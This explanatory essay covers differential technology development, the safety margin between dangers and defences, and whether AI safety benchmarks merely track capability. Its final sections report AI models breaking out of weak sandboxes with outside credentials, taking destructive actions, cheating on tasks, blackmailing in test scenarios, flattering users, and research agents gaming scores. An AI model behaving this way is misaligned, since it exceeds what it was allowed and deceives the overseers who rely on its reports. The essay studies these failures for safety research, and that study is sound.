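In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that profitable technologies are hard to ban. With many independent governments and limited surveillance, some developers will evade a ban, and a single breach could be fatal if the technology is a self-replicating weapon. He thought people had more influence over how fast technologies develop, and perhaps over the order in which they arrive. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially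 those that protect against other technologies. In biology, for example, governments would fund vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and try to delay biological weapons.

Bostrom argues in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that even if every important technology arrives in the end, it still matters when it arrives, who develops it and in what context. *Differential technological development*, an introduction on the EA Forum, quotes this as an answer to the common objection that somebody will eventually develop any feasible technology. Bostrom also notes that scientists who call funding cuts futile almost never turn down extra money on the ground that researchers abroad would do the same work anyway.

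In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody could choose a safer order if the colours were a complete surprise, so he imagines that the balls have textures that hint at their colour. Strings also tie some balls together, so that pulling out one drags out others. He wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones or, failing that, as soon afterwards as possible, so that other measures or luck can carry people through the gap. For example, he says scientists should avoid working on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make nuclear weapons easier to build, but should improve the monitoring of disease outbreaks. He concedes that good timing can't solve the problem if attackers keep the advantage permanently.

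*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea for governments and research funders that support many technologies at once. The table gives the paper's four categories. Most of the examples come from a separate book chapter, *Differential Technology Development*, by Anders Sandberg, who also co-wrote the paper.

| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
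| Risk-increasing | Does gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe | Power plants that burn fossil fuels |
| Safety | Reduces the harm by modifying the risky technology | Equipment that captures a plant's carbon emissions |
| Defensive | Reduces the risk without modifying the risky technology | A vaccine against an engineered virus |
| Substitute | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Solar power |

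Sandberg also uses solar power as evidence that deliberate acceleration can work. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of total shipments, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90 percent. As an example of a safety technology, he cites the code locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s. The armed forces resented the locks and may have set the codes to all zeros. Sandberg concludes that safety features often do little when engineers add them late, so order matters within a single project too.

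The paper appeared in a journal as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), with the approach's new name in its title. In 2022, its authors had described the approach as one way to generate policy options, which governments would then have to weigh against their other priorities.

### Knowledge, institutions and "d/acc"

In a 2012 paper quoted in Convergence Analysis's guide to these terms, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that Bostrom's principle was too narrow for AI safety, because a good outcome also depends on solving problems in decision theory and value theory before anyone builds superhuman AI. They called for "differential intellectual progress", in which work on the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of safety outpaces work on capability. Under this broader principle, protective work could include theorems and philosophical arguments as well as technologies.

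Brian Tomasik extended the idea further by tentatively suggesting speeding up social science and cosmopolitanism relative to technology as a whole, because he thinks technology on average increases risk. Bostrom's original principle doesn't cover this, since it compares technologies only with each other. Convergence Analysis proposes the still broader term "differential progress", which could include the spread of democracy, but warns that differential progress isn't the same as doing good. For example, delaying a very slightly risky medicine might reduce risk and still leave people worse off. These extensions cover more of what matters but are harder to measure, because a change like the growth of cosmopolitanism has no clear arrival date, as a new vaccine does.

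Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the idea a more political form in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. He called it "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for "defensive", "decentralised" or "differential". He wants developers to favour technologies that make defence easier than attack, including protection against disease, secure software and tools that help people spot false information. He believes that where defence is easy, people can live safely without giving great power to a central protector, citing mountainous Switzerland as an example.

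*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that relying on defensive technology is unlikely to work, because defences would be needed against every kind of weapon of mass destruction. With five kinds of weapon and an independent 90 percent chance of an adequate defence against each, the chance of being protected against all five would be only 59 percent. This is a good objection to relying on defensive technology alone, but each defence would still remove some of the danger.

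### The safety margin

The principle can be turned into a measure, the safety margin, which is the date a danger arrives minus the date adequate protection against it is ready. If terrorists will be able to engineer a pandemic from 2038 and adequate vaccines will be ready in 2036, the margin is two years. If the vaccines won't be ready until 2040, the margin is minus two, and the world will spend two years without adequate vaccines. By this measure, an advance helps if it increases the margin.

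An advance can make protection arrive sooner and still reduce how far ahead of the threat it arrives. Suppose that in 2026 a malicious group needs 12 years of laboratory work to design a pandemic virus. Defenders need 4 years of laboratory work to develop a vaccine against the whole family of viruses, and then 6 years to build factories and distribute it. They would finish in 2036, two years before the group could design the virus. If an AI system doubled the speed of everyone's laboratory work from 2026 but didn't speed up construction or distribution, defenders would finish in 2034, two years after the group could design the virus.

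| Situation | Danger arrives | Protection ready | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advance | 2038 | 2036 | +2 years |
| Laboratory work runs twice as fast | 2032 | 2034 | −2 years |
| Laboratory work runs twice as fast and governments halve the building time | 2032 | 2031 | +1 year |

The AI system brings the vaccine forward by two years, which sounds like progress, but it brings the virus forward by six. If *v* is the speed of laboratory work relative to today's, the margin in years is

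margin = 12/*v* − (4/*v* + 6) = 8/*v* − 6

The defenders' margin over the attackers falls to zero when laboratory work is only a third faster than today. Attackers gain more because AI speeds up all of their work, but not the building that defenders also have to do. Governments could make the margin positive again by preparing the defenders' factories early, without slowing anyone's research.

Nobody knows exactly when a dangerous technology or the defense against it will arrive. If the error in each predicted date follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years, and the two errors are independent, a defense expected two years before the danger still has a 36 percent chance of arriving after it. If the defense is expected two years after the danger, that chance is 64 percent. The risk from a gap depends on both its length and the yearly chance of catastrophe without the defense.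 At 5 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe over two years is almost 10 percent.

The date by which protection must be in place is also easy to get wrong. Sandberg's clearest example of the principle in use is the race to replace today's encryption before quantum computers can break it. Replacing it just before then may be too late, because an eavesdropper can record messages now and decode them later. If a hospital has to keep its records secret for 20 years, and a powerful enough quantum computer arrives in 2040, the hospital needed the new encryption by 2020.

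Faster science can help defenders more than attackers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) includes a model in which large organisations do most of the defending and small groups, such as terrorists, acquire each capability *T* years later. If science grows at a rate *g* a year, the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities is proportional to (1 + *g*)^*T*. With a lag of 20 years and equal odds that a discovery helps either side, the ratio is 1.49 at 2 percent growth and 2.19 at 4 percent, because science advances further during the same lag.

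AI could weaken this advantage. If it gives small groups access to half the capabilities they would otherwise have to wait for, the ratios fall to 1.20 and 1.37. If it gives them access to all of them, the advantage disappears and faster growth no longer helps. The model also assumes that the lag stays the same when science speeds up, whereas in the vaccine example the attackers catch up. Which assumption is more accurate depends on what slows each side down, which can differ between technologies.

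### Should superintelligence come before nanotechnology?

In 2002 Bostrom included superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting". His argument was about order:

1. Humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, whatever else it invents.
2. A superintelligence could reduce other dangers by giving advice on policy and speeding up work on defences.
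3. Advanced nanotechnology would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence.
4. It is therefore better for superintelligence to arrive first.

His main exception was that nanotechnology might have to come first if uploading is a better route to superintelligence than AI, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier. In 2000, Yudkowsky had wanted AI to come before nanotechnology for similar reasons.

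Bostrom expected superintelligence to shorten the time between the first dangerous nanomachines and adequate defences against them. If the defences would normally take three years longer to develop than the weapons, and superintelligence makes work on both a hundred times as fast, the gap shrinks to 11 days. Michael Nielsen replies in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) that this is far from obvious. If superintelligence helps attackers more than defenders, it makes the situation worse. Even if it speeds up both kinds of research equally, people might need months or years to install the defences around the world.

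The argument also assumes that the superintelligence is safe, a condition Sandberg makes explicit by writing "(safe)" before "superintelligent AI" when he describes it. Suppose that nanotechnology without superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, that superintelligence carries a 30 percent risk, and that a safe superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology entirely. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 30 percent. If nanotechnology comes first and the risk from superintelligence stays the same, the total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37 percent, so Bostrom's order is safer. But if the extra years let researchers reduce the risk from superintelligence to 20 percent, the total falls to 28 percent and the opposite order is safer. The two orders are equally risky if the delay reduces the risk from superintelligence to about 22 percent, so the argument depends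 on how much safer superintelligence would become during the delay.

Open Philanthropy tried to estimate this trade-off in an early analysis of differential technological development. It used a 2008 survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophes, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19 percent. AI accounted for 5 percentage points of this, and the other 14 come to about 0.16 a year if spread evenly from 2015 to 2100. If safe AI would end the other risks, getting it a year sooner avoids that much risk but leaves a year less to prepare. If it would take 20 more years of research to halve the risk from AI, each lost year adds 0.125 points and hurrying is slightly better, but if it would take only 10, each lost year adds 0.25 points and hurrying is worse.

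The analyst had little confidence in the survey and listed many other weaknesses. One is that hurrying may not change the order. If AI is due in 2050 and molecular manufacturing in 2060, AI will arrive first anyway, and bringing it forward to 2045 does nothing about the dangers of molecular manufacturing. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that AI should be delayed because it is probably the largest transition risk. Another year of alignment research may therefore be worth having even if governments can't delay the other dangerous technologies. But the delay should end once the growing chance of something like self-replicating nanomachines outweighs the benefit of another year of research.

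Nielsen suspects that people's views on the order in which technologies should arrive depend on what worries them most. In 2002, many people were publicly worried about nanotechnology and fewer about superintelligence. Today the reverse is true, and he doubts that many would now call work on superintelligence protective. Still, he has come to think it at least plausible that people will need superintelligent AI to develop adequate protection.

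### Computer security as a test

Computer security is a better test of the safety margin than nanotechnology, because attackers and defenders both already use AI. Defenders can use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification on every input the specification covers, including untested ones. Such proofs have required a lot of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to greatly reduce this work. AI systems often make things up, but this matters less here because a small, trusted program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones. The AI system can then try again.

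A proof about a program covers only the properties in its specification, so it doesn't guarantee that the program is secure. It also protects only the people who install the verified version. If few organisations install it, counting protection from its invention could give a positive margin even though the margin for the victims of an attack was negative. To be useful, the measure has to count protection from when the people at risk are using it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines, with a concrete plan for getting people to adopt the verified code, and using other security measures for larger programs.

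Counting verified programs and counting attacks wouldn't show which side is gaining, because the two counts measure different things. More attacks may mean more failed attempts, and the verified programs may be ones that few people use. The best evidence would be a safety margin for individual flaws, namely the time from the disclosure of a flaw to the first attack that uses it, minus the time until, say, 90 percent of affected machines have the repair. Suppose that one year the typical attack comes after 5 days and the repairs take 40, and the next year the attack comes after 2 days and the repairs take 20. The margin has improved from −35 days to −18, although attackers have become faster. Other data would help to check this result:

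- the share of serious flaws that defenders find and repair before anyone exploits them
- the cost of breaking into a fixed set of well-maintained systems, which security researchers could measure every few months with the newest AI tools
- the share of attempted break-ins that succeed, and the losses they cause, among organisations that record them in the same way every year
- the share of software in actual use that runs on verified code, and how many of the previous year's break-ins those proofs would have prevented

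Without such data, we have only a rough argument about when attackers and defenders would benefit. Attackers may gain from AI in the short run, because they can use a new tool the day they get it, while defenders have to persuade many organisations to change their systems. The proofs could matter more in the long run, since a proven property stays proven until someone changes the code.

### Can anyone tell which technologies protect?

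Using the safety margin requires people to know which technologies are dangerous and which are protective. Nielsen gives several examples that can be both. A country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack may prevent a war, but it also allows the country to devastate another. Some people see devices that connect brains to computers as an obvious way for humans to keep up with AI, while others see an obvious way for companies or governments to control people. Bostrom advises against any form of geoengineering that would let individuals drastically alter the climate, but others see geoengineering as a defence against climate change.

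Sandberg says the judgement is sometimes easy, especially when a technology acts directly on the problem, as quantum-safe encryption does. It is hardest for general-purpose technologies with many indirect effects, which makes the measure much less useful for AI. An analyst could reasonably apply it to a tool that screens synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences, but not to a new AI model that can help with almost anything.

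A technology's effects are also hardest to predict when the technology is easiest to control. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. Early on, a government could still change how a technology develops but doesn't know what its effects will be. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses and customers depend on the technology, and change is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this as a tension between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control. Sandberg gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet scientist who studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used it to develop a stealth bomber.

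Some dangers are foreseeable, however. Physicists knew long before the first nuclear weapon that nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones. When a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly, people can also learn from the early versions, as they did with cars. Sandbrink and colleagues add that the approach can still help late in a technology's spread. For example, governments began to promote clean energy when fossil fuels were already in use everywhere. The dilemma is more serious for AI if a single system could cause an irreversible disaster, because there may be no later chance to correct the mistake.

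Someone also has to decide what counts as protective, and that person may have interests of their own. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that could reduce risk. Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default, and notes that many people see it as a tool of tyranny. He also worries that answering the dangers of technology with more technology shifts power towards technical experts. Under Buterin's approach, developers favour defence in general, so they don't have to decide which governments or companies to trust with powerful weapons, but they still have to decide what counts as defence.

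Sandberg sees an advantage in having many funders who decide separately, because a good protective project needs only one of them to recognise its value. But this also makes mistakes more likely, because a harmful project that looks protective needs only one supporter too. Nielsen recommends that people with different views evaluate each technology independently and repeat their evaluations regularly. This would at least reveal disagreements before the money is spent.

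Finally, protection may encourage people to take more risks. Nielsen's example is the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States in the 1980s. The shield would have been purely defensive, but many analysts feared that a country safe from retaliation would be more willing to strike first, and that the Soviet Union might act rashly in response. An AI company could behave similarly. If a new safeguard halves the chance of disaster each time the company uses a system for dangerous work, and the company then uses the system three times as often, the total risk rises by about half.

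People don't always cancel out added safety by taking more risks. After the crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, other manufacturers learned to build much safer aircraft, and flying is now extremely safe even though far more people do it. Nielsen attributes this to a "safety loop", in which passengers can see the danger and avoid airlines or aircraft they don't trust. The loop is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders, takes years to appear or is hard to trace. A company that takes more risks with AI because it trusts its safeguards may endanger many people who aren't its customers, so it has less commercial reason to be careful than an airline does.

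## Can a piece of AI research be scored by how much it helps safety?

A method that makes AI systems safer can also make them more profitable and so speed up development of the next generation. Judging whether the method makes the transition safer therefore requires weighing the accidents it prevents against the harm from faster progress.

### Is twice as fast enough?

In the 2013 argument over economic growth, one LessWrong commenter wrote that, on paper, even an innovation that speeds up Friendly AI twice as much as it speeds up AI in general would probably be a bad idea, unless Friendly AI were impossible without it.

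This is easy to test with numbers. Suppose dangerous AI is 20 years away, and an innovation makes safety researchers 20 percent faster and everyone else in AI 10 percent faster. AI then arrives after 18.2 years. The effect on the safety margin depends on how much safety work is left:

| Safety work left | Margin without the innovation | Margin with it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | −10 years | −6.8 years |
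| 20 years | 0 | +1.5 years |
| 10 years | +10 years | +9.8 years |
| 5 years | +15 years | +14.0 years |

The innovation reduces the margin only when safety research is already far ahead, and then the loss hardly matters. For small speed-ups, an innovation helps if the ratio of the safety speed-up to the AI speed-up is greater than the ratio of AI work left to safety work left. With 20 years of AI work and 30 years of safety work left, the first ratio must exceed two thirds.

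But the commenter could still be right if the innovation speeds up only part of the safety work. Suppose Friendly AI needs 30 years of theory and, in parallel, 15 years of work on testing tools. An innovation that helps only with the tools shortens that work by 2.5 years, but the theory still takes 30 years. Because AI also arrives 1.8 years sooner, the margin worsens from −10 years to −11.8. This may be why the commenter made an exception for indispensable innovations.

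The commenter also pointed out that the Friendly AI field was tiny, so small additions to it could matter a lot. A tool that saves each of two fields ten researcher-years of work would save a year for a field of 10 people, but less than four days for a field of 1,000.

### Safety gained and capability gained

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed that safety researchers measure how their work affects both safety and general capabilities. They call an unintended gain in capability a "capabilities externality". A method that makes a model safer without changing its general abilities clearly helps. The overall effect is uncertain if the method also makes the model more intelligent, because a more intelligent model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to improve the "safety-capabilities ratio", and advise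 the most cautious to avoid raising capability at all.

A researcher would measure how much a method improves both a safety score and a standard measure of ability, such as accuracy at recognising photographs. Hendrycks and Mazeika's example is anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike its training data. More accurate image models tend to be better at this, but some methods improve anomaly detection without making the model much more accurate.

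Capability research and safety research overlap. Training a model on a large body of general data before its main task is ordinary capability research, but it also makes the model more robust. Truthfulness sounds like a safety goal, but part of it is knowing more facts, which is a capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest working on the other parts, honesty and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right).

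They also answer the objection that safety research needs more capable systems. They argue that plenty of neglected problems can be studied already, and that the rest of the field will supply the capability anyway. They doubt that a well-meaning team could keep a large lead by racing ahead, and think its money would do more good in safety research. They give more weight to the worry that safety work could create false confidence and lead companies to release systems too early.

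But the ratio is a poor way to rank projects. A method that adds 10 points of safety and 2 of capability has a ratio of 5, while one that adds 1 point of safety and 0.1 of capability has a ratio of 10, though it does a tenth as much for safety. A method with a trivial safety benefit and no effect on capability has an infinite ratio. Safety points and capability points also aren't comparable, since nobody knows how many marks on a mathematics exam are worth one mark on a test of honesty. As the arithmetic above shows, the ratio a method needs also depends on how much safety and capability work is left. Showing that a method barely changes capability is less ambitious, but it avoids most of these problems.

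### How "Safetywashing" tested the tests

This approach assumes that safety scores measure something other than capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether they do. Hendrycks and Mazeika were among the co-authors, and the title is their word for passing off gains in capability as gains in safety. The method has four steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each language model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The study did this separately for 26 chat models, which developers had trained to follow instructions, and 27 base models, which mostly just continue a text.
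2. Rescale every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark dominates because its scores are more spread out.
3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that best separates the models, using a technique called principal component analysis. This sum is each model's capability score. It accounted for 71 percent of the variation among chat models and 78 percent among base models.
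4. Run the same models on a safety benchmark, arranged so that higher scores are safer, and compare the two rankings.

The comparison uses Spearman's correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then, when there are no ties,

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 on safety, it is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Ren and colleagues found that capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, and they treated anything below 0.4 as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

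| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Hard science questions, used in research on supervising superhuman AI | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Treating groups of people equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
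| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards) written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not repeating a user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Many also correlated with the computing power used in training, so a company could improve its safety results just by training a bigger model.

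Sometimes the correlation with accuracy depended on the choice of formula. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the root mean squared calibration error, another measure, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error, *p*(1 − *p*) in the simplest case, where *p* is how often the model is right. Suppose one model is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time, and another is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the extra term is 0.24 for the first and 0.09 for the second. A lower score is better, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated.

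### What newer studies found

The models tested in *Safetywashing* are now old, but newer tests show much the same problem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) covers 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Its main analysis uses the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to scores on other benchmarks with the same label. The broad findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

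The bias benchmark BBQ is an example. A typical question mentions a man and a woman who often go to the gym and asks which one is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. A model might choose the man because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score is the same either way. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

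Tests of refusal were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so researchers who run both kinds of test can catch a model that refuses everything. Desai and colleagues also found that a test's format, such as multiple choice or free answers marked by an AI grader, was a better predictor than its subject of which benchmarks would agree. Two safety tests may therefore agree partly because they use the same kind of grader.

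Safety may not be a single quantity that can be compared with capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks. One underlying ability explained 47 percent of the variation, while three explained 77 percent and fitted the data much better. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the *Safetywashing* data and found that many of the benchmarks that didn't track capability were also largely unrelated to each other, apart from three jailbreak tests. So a method could improve one safety score and leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

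Benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks, have further problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four of them with up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. On AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest of 18 models, but it was also among the weakest on hard science questions. A more competent successor could score worse without being more likely to attempt harmful tasks.

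Another benchmark, R-Judge, tests how well models spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that produced valid answers.

Wang and colleagues also show how unreliable correlations from a few models can be. Across seven models, recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. In another comparison, more capable models were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios, but the correlation between capability and safety weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 when the number of models rose from 21 to 40. *Safetywashing* tested enough chat models (26) to show that many safety tests resemble capability tests, but the exact correlations could easily change with a different set of models.

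### If capability brings safety with it

A safety gain can be real even when it correlates highly with capability. If a medical AI recommends fewer dangerous doses because it knows more medicine, patients are safer, even if the model is also better at mathematics.

Ren and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that companies will improve such properties anyway as they build more capable models, so safety researchers add more by working on problems that won't go away by themselves. They also argue that total risk can rise even as many safety scores improve, because the same models contain more knowledge about weapons. In a companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, they add that the ideal would be to find training techniques that make as many safety properties as possible improve with capability.

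That ideal creates a problem for their measure. If a safety technique works best on capable models and every company adopts it, scores on the benchmark it improves will start to rise with capability. The benchmark would then look like a tool for safetywashing because safety research had succeeded. A reader of the post similarly argued that newer models are usually more capable and have also had more safety training, so the correlation may just reflect the order in which companies did things. If companies removed knowledge of weapons from their best models, the strong negative correlation for WMDP could turn positive. A co-author agreed that the correlations don't show cause and effect and may not hold for future models, but considered them a practical starting point for predicting which problems will persist.

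This is a reasonable defence of using the correlations to choose research topics, provided that models become capable enough to be reliable before they become dangerous. But a correlation across many models can't score a particular piece of research. That requires comparing the same model with and without the new method. Ren and colleagues discuss requiring this comparison but find the rule too easy to ignore, since people soon go back to comparing different models. That is a problem of enforcement, and journals or funders could insist on the comparison.

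### The hard case of human feedback

Even a perfect comparison of two models would not measure what happens after a company sells the better one. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People repeatedly choose the better of two answers from a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly. OpenAI used this method to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

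Critics see feedback training as capability research labeled as safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that because people prefer intelligent assistants, training a model on people's preferences can amount to making it more intelligent. The high correlation for MT-Bench fits this view. Critics object more strongly to the commercial effects. Feedback training helped turn models that were awkward to use into a product that millions of people wanted, and the success of ChatGPT set off a rush of investment in AI.

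Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, defended it in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers need basic alignment methods to work before they can make much progress on harder problems, such as supervising systems whose work people can't check. He thought RLHF's commercial effect was fairly small, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well at the time and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also argued that without RLHF, people might have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more sudden change.

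The two sides are comparing the same history with different alternatives:

| What companies would have done without the safety researchers' work | Effect of the work on the pace of AI | Effect of the work on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Developed the same method a few months later | Faster by a few months at most | A few months' head start |
| Sold chatbots trained by imitation | Little change | Earlier experience with a method that later became important |
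| Had no popular chatbot for years | Possibly faster by years | Earlier experience, but less time to prepare |

The critics' case is strongest if no popular chatbot would have appeared for years without the method, and Christiano's is strongest if chatbots trained by imitation would have sold almost as well. If companies would have developed the method themselves within months, the researchers deserve little blame for the boom and little credit for the safety benefits, unless they used their head start for work that the companies would have neglected.

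ChatGPT's success can't settle this, because it shows that people wanted a helpful chatbot, but not that human feedback was the only way to build one. Records of commercial teams' plans from before 2022 would be better evidence, as would tests of whether customers would have paid almost as much for a model trained by imitation. The sudden change that Christiano feared is harder to investigate because it didn't happen.

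### Should alignment research chase a score?

Some researchers want to give safety work a clearer target. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) contrasts alignment with other parts of AI research, where people usually know whether they are making progress. Someone designing a new kind of neural network, for example, can check whether it predicts text better than the old one. Alignment researchers have no agreed measure like this, so beginners don't know what to work on and a few prominent people largely set the field's direction.

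Marks's proposal covers alignment auditing, the search for hidden goals and bad behaviour in AI systems. Researchers would plant faults in a set of test models and ask an AI agent to find them, with and without a new tool. If the agent found 40 of 100 faults without the tool and 55 with it, the tool would score 15 points. The same audit can be run twice with only the tool changed, a comparison nobody can make for the whole world.

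Richard Ngo objected that great science produces new concepts, which people can't score on the old scale. He argued that if physicists after Galileo had agreed on a number to improve, they would have missed most of what came later. He also thinks alignment is a serious problem partly because AI researchers already pursue scores without understanding the minds they build. In his view, a bad metric is worse than none. Marks agreed about bad metrics but said he was defending one particular metric, not metrics in general. He added that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to prove an insight, as physicists did with the atomic bomb in 1945.

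*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* says the score wasn't ready for use. There was only one good test model for open-ended audits, and Marks later estimated that building it had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has since provided 56 models with hidden behaviours, including secret loyalties and opposition to AI regulation, that they don't disclose when asked. These models make the score more practical, but it still measures only success at finding faults that researchers thought to plant.

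How research is scored matters more now that AI systems do research, because they can work towards a score day and night. In April, *Takes on Automating Alignment* (2026) urged researchers to try turning their problems into tasks that an AI system can improve at step by step. A month later, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, 2026) warned that much alignment research has no clear standard of success and that people judge it badly. AI systems under pressure to get good results would tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. The result could be a convincing but false case that a system is safe, even if no AI system was trying to deceive anyone.

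The best test of score-driven research so far deals with problems that do have benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of AI agents to work on ten faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Each new training method was scored by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores across several benchmarks, which is zero if any one of them fails to improve. For all ten faults, the leading methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over, as one would expect from Goodhart's law.

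The agents beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults for which people made proposals. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods that the study reported as successes came from cheating.

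The study also checked each method's effect on capability, but only to reject methods that clearly damaged it. The check could miss a fall of up to about 11 to 13 points, and scores for following instructions fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check also set no limit on gains in capability, which were Hendrycks and Mazeika's concern. Both losses and gains can make a safety method fail, because companies may refuse to use one that makes their product worse, and one that makes it much better may speed up the race.

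None of this answers Ngo, because the agents started with faults that people had already named and learned to measure. Marks has suggested a harder test, in which auditors examine released models and try to find faults that users later discovered. One candidate is a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering users. The score will deserve more trust if tools that do well on planted faults also find these natural ones when the auditors don't know in advance what to look for.

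## Are newer AI systems getting safer as they get more capable?

In most published tests, newer AI models misbehave much less often than older ones, but Anthropic, the AI company behind many of these results, has raised its estimate of the risk from its models. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model the company had released, yet rates its risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The *System Card* (September 2026) for the models two releases later put the risk at "low rather than very low".

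These two findings are compatible because the tests measure how often a model misbehaves, while the risk also depends on what happens when it does. An alignment evaluation puts a model through many constructed scenarios and reports the percentage in which it misbehaves. A typical scenario gives the model a job and a temptation, such as a program to repair and a password left in a file, and evaluators check whether it uses the password. The result covers only temptations that the evaluators thought of. A model can also score well because it is too weak to misbehave, as some did on AgentHarm, but this is unlikely to explain the scores of the most capable models.

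### The falling rates

The newest results are for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from Anthropic's most capable line, released in November 2026. Anthropic placed several models in a deliberately weak sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to limit what a program can reach, and counted how often each one used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5, released in June, and 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5, which belongs to a less capable line.

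Earlier tests show falls of similar size. *Overview* and *Section 4a*, two parts of an online summary of Anthropic's April results, give the figures for Mythos Preview in this table:

| Behaviour in the test | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions | 25% (two generations before Mythos Preview) | 0.8% (Mythos Preview) |
| Cheating while operating a computer's desktop, despite a prompt against it | 31.6% (Opus 4.6), 20.6% (Sonnet 4.6) | 3.8% (Mythos Preview) |
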